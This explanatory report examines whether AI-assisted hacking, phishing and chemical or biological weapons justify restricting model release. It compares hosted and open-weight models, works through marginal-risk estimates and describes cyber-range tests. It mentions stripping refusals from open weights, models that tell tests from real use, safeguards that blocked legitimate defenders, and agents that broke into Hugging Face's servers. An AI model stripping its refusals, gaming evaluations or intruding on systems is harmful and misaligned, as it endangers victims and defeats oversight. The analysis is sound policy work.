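# Whether AI-assisted cyberattacks, phishing, and biological or chemical weapons justify restricting the release of AI models

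## What it means to restrict a model, and which harms are at issue

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software, look for flaws in it, draft letters and answer questions about laboratory work. These abilities can also help people break into networks, commit fraud or try to make weapons, so some developers and governments limit who can access a model and on what terms.

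### Hosted and open-weight models

A model consists mostly of its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the result is a set of files that anyone can copy. A person who has the files and large enough computers can run the model and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

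A developer can keep a model's weights and run the model on its own computers, so that users send requests and receive only the answers. This is called a hosted, or closed, model. A developer can also post the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", though loosely, since most developers keep back the training data and much of the code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what matter for misuse, because a person needs them to repurpose the model.

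The two arrangements differ in monitoring, refusal and recall.

The operator of a hosted model can watch what people do with it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that people had used the model "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and told CBS News that it had banned and reported accounts that misused it. Nobody can do that for a model that people run on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, suggests some indirect substitutes, such as watching the altered versions that people post publicly, but concedes that these do not close the gap. Monitoring of hosted models is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the company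 may see less of users who arrive through another firm's platform, and treats arrangements in which OpenAI retains no data as a reason to limit access.

Developers train both hosted and open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. A host can also filter requests and answers, but those filters run on its own machines and aren't part of the weights. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. CBS News searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for "abliterated", slang for a model stripped of its refusals, and found more than 8,000 entries. Hosted models can also fail to refuse, sometimes because the host lets customers fine-tune them, but the host can then fix the fault for every user at once. A publisher of weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch to it.

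The starkest difference between closed and open models is that only a closed model can be recalled. The release notes on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* record that the earlier Mythos 5 was unavailable to customers for a period, then returned to a set of US organizations with the US government's approval. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but open weights have "no undo button", in the phrase of Özcan and colleagues. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find one that somebody has saved or reposted. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

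### Degrees of restriction

The strictest restriction is not to release the model, so that only its developer can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Google's Flamingo as an example.

Another form of restriction is trusted access, in which the developer gives the full capabilities only to users it has vetted. The vetted group can be small or fairly large. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organizations, and it later invited about 150 more, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Also in April 2026, OpenAI announced that it was extending its own scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. These users pass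 identity checks and may then apply for higher tiers. Those in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

General hosted access with safeguards is the usual commercial arrangement. Anyone with an account can use the model, while the operator filters content, logs use and bans accounts. Hosts vary in how much access they give. Some offer only a chat window, and some let customers' programs send requests directly. Others sell fine-tuning, which gives customers part of the control that hosting is meant to keep with the operator.

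Finally, some developers publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but the licence is hard to enforce against users they cannot monitor. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

"Restricting dissemination" can therefore mean any step short of publishing the weights. A company that sells access to anyone but keeps the weights private is restricting its model, and so is one that gives access to only fifty partners. Access can also change over time. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, and so partly from Z.AI itself.

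### Five threat models

A threat model describes who would do a harm, how, and with what. Developers are often vague about who the attacker would be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, read the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that some specify an attacker's education, budget and months of work, while others name only the harm. The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's identity. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, treat the total harm from misuse as the number of misuses multiplied by the average harm of each, and the five threats differ greatly in both.

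Criminal gangs, state agencies and many amateurs carry out intrusions and malware attacks, and attempts are constant. Amazon's policy covers attackers with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, while Microsoft's covers everyone from low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts. A successful attack may be only a nuisance, but it can also stop a company from operating until it pays a ransom or, at the extreme, damage infrastructure. Models can help at most stages, from choosing a target through finding a flaw and writing code to keeping a foothold afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the evidence strongest for finding flaws and writing code. Its table of trends includes an 87% yearly rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organizations, but it judges AI's part in data and credential theft, including ransomware, to be limited and probably secondary. When the report appeared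 in February, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. Later in the year, OpenAI's own agents (models that act in steps with software tools) broke into Hugging Face's servers, so the possible attackers now include AI systems as well as people.

A worm is malicious code that copies itself from one system to the next. Few people release one, because writing a good one takes skill and the author loses control of where it goes. But a single release amounts to thousands of break-ins, and the damage is occasionally enormous. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and cost companies billions of dollars. A model can help write a worm's code. After release, it could also choose the worm's next step on each machine, which would let the worm adapt where older ones repeated a fixed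 method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experimental malware that consults a hosted model while it runs and stalls once the provider suspends the account. At that time, models were too large to carry inside the malware. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on his own servers would avoid that risk of suspension, though he would still need to keep the servers online.

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or a way into a network, and spear phishing means tailoring the message to one person. The typical actor is a fraudster with little technical skill, although spies do it too. Phishing is by far the most frequently attempted of the five harms. Most successes cost one victim a modest sum, but some lead to a serious intrusion. A model helps early, by researching the target and writing the message. The low cost is a large part of the concern,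 since in 2023 Anderljung and Hazell priced 750 words of machine-written text at $0.002. They also noted that it is awkward for a model to refuse these requests, because a phishing message can read exactly like a marketing email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it very likely that AI has contributed to the observed rise in phishing, a judgment it does not make about ransomware.

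Attempted chemical attacks are rarer. Developers are usually concerned with a terrorist or a small group with some scientific training, rather than a state programme. A successful attack can kill dozens of people, conceivably thousands, but the harm does not keep spreading, because chemicals do not reproduce. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money. Its attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. A model could help someone choose or design a compound, plan the work and find out why a step has failed, but it cannot supply the ingredients. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

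Pandemic pathogens involve the fewest attempts but the greatest potential harm, since an agent that spreads from person to person could kill millions from one release. Zhang's survey shows that developers worry about two kinds of attacker. The first is a novice, which Anthropic's policy describes as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second is an expert-backed team with moderate resources that might make something new. A model could help with planning, obtaining material and above all troubleshooting, where it might substitute for tacit knowledge, the practical skill people normally learn in the lab. Experts disagree about whether novices or trained people gain more from this help, and novices would still have to acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

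### From the model to the harm

A model cannot do damage alone in any of the five cases. Harm also requires supporting software, physical or digital means, and a vulnerable target. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor assembles AI and non-AI capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse does harm, and society responds. The table splits the capabilities into three links, adds the target, and marks where a control could act.

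| Link | Intrusion, worms, phishing | Chemical and biological weapons | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Finds flaws, writes code and messages | Explains, plans, troubleshoots, designs | Withholding, vetting of users, removal of hazardous training data, refusal training |
| Harness or application | Command line, browser, mailing tools | Design software, laboratory automation | Filters, logs, account bans, limits on tools |
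| Materials | Servers, accounts | Synthetic DNA, precursor chemicals, equipment | Customer checks, screening of orders, export controls |
| Target | Software, staff, inboxes | People | Software patches, stronger logins, mail filters; disease surveillance, vaccines |

After the last link there is still the police, whose prospects improve if somebody earlier in the chain has kept records.

The first two rows depend on each other. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and divides up its work, and the operator of a hosted service can build controls into it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can write their own harness without those controls. The lower rows do not change when weights become public. For example, a DNA supplier can screen an order whether or not a model helped to draft it.

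The dispute over restriction is about whether the model itself has to be controlled, or whether controls on uses, materials and targets would be enough and would burden everyone else less. OpenAI writes that cyber "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." Both statements are true, but both come from interested parties. OpenAI sells access, and Microsoft and NVIDIA signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Neither statement establishes that those other controls would be enough if the model were freely available, and the answer may well differ between a phishing email and a virus.

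### Uplift and marginal risk

Two measures recur in the evidence. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other means available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and public information already allow.

Suppose a hardware shop is deciding whether to sell a lock-picking kit. A beginner with wire and a few online videos can open two front doors in ten, and with the kit he can open six. The kit's uplift, compared with wire and videos, is four doors in ten. Its marginal risk is the number of extra burglaries the town will suffer because this shop sells it. That number is close to zero if the shop across the road already stocks an equally good kit, and small if local burglars mostly climb through open windows. But if no other shop has such a kit and the locks are all that keeps people out, the same uplift could lead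 to many more burglaries.

A model's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. An uplift trial gives one group of people a model, withholds it from another and compares their results. The second group usually has ordinary internet access, so the trial measures what the model adds to internet access, not what it adds to the tools and models already in circulation. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still fail to make this second comparison systematically.

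The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that marginal risk has its own weakness, because small increases can add up. If each new model helps attackers only slightly more than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing, even though ten releases together have greatly increased what a beginner can do.

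## Theory: when restriction would reduce harm

Withholding a model prevents harm only if it stops people who could not do the same damage by other means. That depends on the attackers, the defences they face and the other models available, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether withholding it would prevent harm.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing what open-weight models add to a particular threat. One of its worked examples is the automated search for software flaws.

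The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have (in this example, anyone from a lone hacker to a state). The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open-weight models. This risk is already considerable, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers have also long had fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to software until something breaks. The third step is to assess existing defences. Defenders also run fuzzers, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

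The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, given the findings of the second and third steps. An analyst can compare an open release with the world as it is or with a hosted release of the same model, but the second comparison requires checking that the host's safeguards work. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws. They also doubted that hosts would reliably catch such users, since most people who look for flaws have good reasons. The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could adapt to any new risk. For example, researchers had already used language models to increase the coverage of a popular fuzzer, a tool that tests software for flaws. The last step is to write down the uncertainties and assumptions.

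They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same six steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models let non-experts target a chosen person and plausible defences are weak.

The paper's conclusion about cyberattacks holds only under the assumptions listed in its sixth step, that defenders keep better access than attackers to the best tools and that better models do not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the conclusion needs reassessing. Defenders may still have better access, but partly because of trusted-access schemes, which are themselves a restriction.

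Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of spear phishing, for example, left out existing defences such as spam filters. They noted that an incomplete study does not show that the risk is low. They also warned that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover risks that nobody has thought of.

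### Comparing each release only with the last

A rule based on marginal risk would not prevent small increases in risk from adding up across releases. If a regulator allowed each release to add one percentage point to a beginner's chance of success, ten releases could raise that chance from 1% to 11% without breaking the rule.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. A LessWrong post, *Marginal risk is BS*, adds that a developer can pass any marginal-risk test by raising risk at the same rate in smaller steps, and that total risk rises faster as the number of developers grows. A commenter objected that the risks overlap, so an extra developer may add much less than an equal share, and the author accepted the correction. Even with this overlap, total risk keeps rising, though more slowly.

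According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, some AI companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A single careless release could then lead several companies to lower their standards at once. A company may also misjudge a competitor's model because it can't examine it properly.

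The usual reply is to set a tolerable level of total risk first and measure every release against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already released. It finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially firm about open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the earlier model that serves as the baseline.

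Both baselines are useful, but for different decisions. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents almost no harm, however dangerous the two are. A comparison with 2023 can still show that the total risk has passed what society is willing to accept, in which case a remedy has to bind all developers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made a similar point about research papers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They thought researchers should disregard the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to choose a rule, but a developer who follows it alone gives up the benefits of release and gets little of the safety.

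### A formula, worked twice

The considerations so far fit into a rough product:

**Harm avoided = attempts per year × rise in success rate × harm per success × share of attackers actually denied × years until a substitute exists**

Restricting a model's release also means losing benefits, including its ordinary value to everyone who would have used it and the help it would have given defenders in preventing harm.

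All the numbers in this table are invented. The rise in success rate is deliberately the same in both columns.

| Term | Phishing | Pandemic pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 messages | 2 groups |
| Rise in success rate | 0.5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Harm per success | $2,000 | 1,000,000 deaths |
| Share of attackers denied | 10% | 50% |
| Years until a substitute | 0.5 | 1 |
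| **Harm avoided** | **$500,000** | **5,000 expected deaths** |
| **Lost benefits, including defence** | **$3 million** | **300 expected deaths** |

In the phishing column, the model would lead to 5,000 more successful attacks a year, worth $10 million to the fraudsters. But nine in ten fraudsters can write their messages without it, and the rest need to wait only six months, so restriction would prevent only $500,000 in fraud. It would do more harm than good, because it would also forgo $2 million in ordinary business use and allow $1 million in fraud that better mail filters would have caught.

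That result depends most on the share of fraudsters that restriction stops. If the share were 60% instead of 10%, the two sides would be equal. The number of attempts also matters, but the formula is too simple to let it change. Suppose cheap messages triple the attempts while the success rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. Successful frauds would then rise from 20,000 to 75,000 a year, an increase eleven times the one in the table, and restriction would reduce harm overall even if it stopped only 10% of fraudsters.

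In the pathogen column, two attempts a year, each with an extra 0.5 percentage point chance of success, lead to one extra pandemic per hundred years on average. Restriction halves that added risk for one year, which gives a 1 in 200 chance of saving a million people. The 300 deaths counted against restriction come from delayed medical research and weaker disease surveillance. Restriction would still prevent more deaths than it causes if a successful attack killed only 100,000 people, or if there were only one attempt every five years.

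But restriction would do more harm than good if the rise in success rate is below 0.03 percentage points, or if fewer than 3% of the attackers have no alternative. Trials of uplift matter so much for biology because even a million possible deaths cannot justify a restriction if the model adds nothing to the attackers' chances. However, 0.03 points is far too small a difference for a trial with a few hundred people to detect. Experience would not help much either, since the world would look the same with or without the restriction in 199 years out of 200.

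If attackers and defenders wait equally long, the length of the delay does not affect which side wins, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a preprint that formalizes this comparison, examines unequal delays. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, buy hosted access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security staff may have none of those options.

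He models each group's wait for a substitute as random, with a constant rate λ. The chance that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt), and releasing the model immediately gives the group that fraction of the model's usefulness beyond what it would otherwise have had. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so release would help defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. If the rates were 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would help attackers 3.7 times as much.

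Low-skilled attackers have hardly any substitutes, so in Commey's model release gives them nearly the full uplift, and they are the people restriction is most likely to stop. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of cases where low-skilled misuse was in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% where it was in its highest. These percentages are not probabilities. The overall share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how far the assumptions were allowed to vary, and none of the rates comes from measurement.

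### Irreversibility

Published weights cannot be recalled, which matters most when a developer is unsure how dangerous they are. In the pathogen example, suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model provides the uplift in the table and a 90% chance that it provides none. If the developer hosts the model, discovers the problem after three months and withdraws it, the expected toll is 125 deaths. If it publishes the weights and no substitute appears for ten years, the expected toll is 5,000.

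Both figures rest on assumptions that may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A host may not notice biological misuse until after an attack, when it is too late to prevent harm by withdrawing the model. And if someone else would have published an equivalent model a year later, the toll from this release is 500. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for a model well ahead of its rivals, and rather weak for one that already has several equivalents.

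A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. Tse and colleagues point out that comparing a model with others on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, since people may fine-tune the weights later. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the original test less reliable. They propose triggers for re-evaluating a model, but the publisher of open weights can respond to a bad result only by warning people and helping them prepare.

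Some harms under restriction are also irreversible. Thieves can copy a closed model's weights, and giving defenders the model later doesn't undo an intrusion they could have prevented with it. Commey includes a one-off loss for each policy, but his baseline sets it at zero for controlled access and above zero for open weights. When he raises the loss for controlled access, that policy wins about half as often.

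A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are released, which is a good reason to wait when testing or early hosted use is likely to reveal more about the model's risks. This reason weakens as there is less left to learn, and it doesn't justify withholding the model indefinitely.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Security researchers often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether this practice suits AI research. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to produce it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. Model weights are especially useful to people who could run a model but could not afford to train one.

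Defenders need those same abilities, but a fix must also exist and be easy to distribute. Software usually meets both conditions because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Locks do not meet both conditions. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Some biological viruses are even harder to defend against because nobody has managed to make a vaccine. Similarly, knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

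Based on such comparisons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can fix quickly. They also answered the objection that states can build the technology anyway, arguing that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

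Their 2020 paper concerns research publications in general, with text generators such as GPT-2 as the main example. Applied to present threats, the framework gives mixed results even within cybersecurity. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker fix it for everyone within days. But old equipment in a hospital or power station may go unpatched for years, and there the same model favours attackers for as long as the flaw remains. Pathogens look worse for defenders on nearly every factor, except that attackers struggle to apply what they learn. If models make this easier, they weaken the defenders' main advantage.

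### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. The harmful part of a phishing email is often an attachment that the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology. They conclude that the main defences belong where attacks arrive, for instance in mail filters and lists of malicious web addresses.

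This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, and for phishing it is close to decisive. It is weaker against limits on access, because a developer that vets its users draws on context the model lacks about who is asking and why. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that hosted models have a notable potential advantage, since an operator can study an account's whole history and identify malicious use afterwards, but they add that there was little public evidence on how well this works.

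The model may still be the right place for a control even though context matters. Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer that can also be used in bombs, and many countries limit who can buy it. Where to place a control depends on how much harm it would prevent there, compared with elsewhere, and how many innocent people it would hinder. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes roughly this position, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

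The argument is also weaker now for cyberattacks carried out by AI agents. A model that writes one email has no information about the attack, but an agent that chooses the target, breaks in and copies the files has most of the context. A model trained to refuse therefore has more information to act on. For laboratory questions the problem is much the same as in 2024, because a scientist and a terrorist may ask the same thing.

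### Using the delay

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that advanced models could help people commit catastrophic attacks but doubts that governments can keep the ability from spreading. She distinguishes restricting the most advanced models from restricting a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Training the leading model gets more expensive every year, so relatively few organisations can do it, but matching last year's leading model gets cheaper, so the number of people who can reach any fixed level keeps growing. A government trying to contain a fixed level would have to watch ever more people and would still gradually fail.

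Toner proposes treating the time between the first capable model and widely available copies as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments could screen orders of synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly and help infrastructure operators improve their security. She supports modest delays to lengthen the buffer, but not permanent containment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on the spread of AI, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

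The pathogen example shows that how defenders use a delay can matter more than how long it lasts. Once everyone has the model or a substitute, expected deaths rise by 10,000 a year. Over ten years, a one-year delay that stops half the attackers prevents 5,000 of the 100,000 extra deaths. Preparations that cut the harm of each attack by a fifth over the remaining nine years would prevent 18,000. Some of those preparations could happen without any restriction, and the delay's benefit includes only what defenders finish before the ability spreads.

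Selected defenders who get a model before its public release may not finish much protective work in that time. Commey calculates the chance that they put protection in place before the release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would not raise that chance much. In his baseline case, where defenders need about five months and attackers a little over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

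Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones is a few months at most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they grant that a short delay can help defenders but call containment brittle, because one cheap training method could undo it. They also admit that the United States has done little to build the resilience they prefer. If governments do not use the delay to prepare, restriction only postpones the harm, and Toner herself doubts that adaptation would suffice if several new threats arrived within a few years.

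### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined.

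The signatories acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, but argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models. They also argued that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. They added that closed models can fail or be breached, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

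A recent incident supported part of their case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with a hosted model, but its safeguards blocked them, as The Indian Express reported. They then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The safeguards clearly hindered defenders here, but a hosted model with fewer refusals might have worked equally well if Hugging Face had arranged vetted access beforehand.

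Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, and he thought this possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

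Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He presented this as a fear that should be tested, and gave no measurement of it. The signatories also gave no measurements to support their general claim about defence, and their examples came from software.

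All the parties had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

The two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. The signatories can be right about software, where fixes spread quickly, and Amodei can be right about pathogens, where they don't. They disagree mainly about when a government may act. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei would test for dangerous abilities before release. He did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails, but a mandatory test would have little effect unless failure could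 delay or prevent release. A government can reasonably wait for demonstrated harm from phishing, since losses appear early and each is usually small. Waiting is riskier with a pandemic pathogen, because the first demonstrated harm could be the pandemic itself.

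## Tests of models alone: intrusion, malware and worms

The simplest way to test whether a model can hack is to give it a target on computers the tester owns and see how far it gets. Because no human attacker takes part, these tests measure the model's own skill, not its uplift, which is how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. The results are a better guide to real attacks when the target closely resembles a real one.

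### Puzzles, real flaws and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, and the hardest typically require ten years or more. No model could solve any of the hardest tasks before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

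Such puzzles are easy to mark and good for comparing models. But each one tests a single skill and is known to contain a weakness, and nobody is watching for intruders. The best models can also now solve nearly all of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by the time an expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then solved nearly all of the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI could no longer tell where the models' limit lay.

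Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers record how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running code of its choice, which is what an attacker wants. The software is real, but somebody has already found the flaws, and the model doesn't have to choose a victim, deliver the attack or do anything afterwards.

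The model may also have memorized an old flaw from its training data. OpenAI tried to rule this out for GPT-6 Astra by testing it on flaws from the previous three months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model still did substantially better than its predecessor and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

A simulated network, or cyber range, is a set of virtual machines arranged like a company's network. The model usually starts with access to the network and must combine many steps to reach a goal. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for security, describes how models that do well on single tasks often fail when they must put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

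Ranges are the most realistic of these tests, but most have had no one defending the network. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as one of the faults of puzzles, and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. The ranges on which AISI published results in the first half of 2026 still had no active defenders.

### The 32-step attack

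AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and taking apart unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works alone with standard hacking tools and may process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

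In April 2026 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was giving only to selected organisations, became the first model to finish the test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 in 10.

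By then AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. No model had completed that range before. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure there was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The rise in the average number of steps and the growing number of models that finish are better evidence of progress. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, had the best result on this cyber range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier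 cyber performance*.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. AISI declined to say the same of well-defended networks, because the test range had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. A real attacker who failed could try again, but each failed attempt would give the victim another chance to notice.

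### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The table adds AISI's earlier results.

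| Model | Weights | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest American models (July) | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The gap was wider on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it did not reach the final stage, which is running code of its own choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models reached it on 20. K3 could therefore carry out much of an attack on a network full of weaknesses, but it was far worse at turning a flaw in a modern browser into a working exploit.

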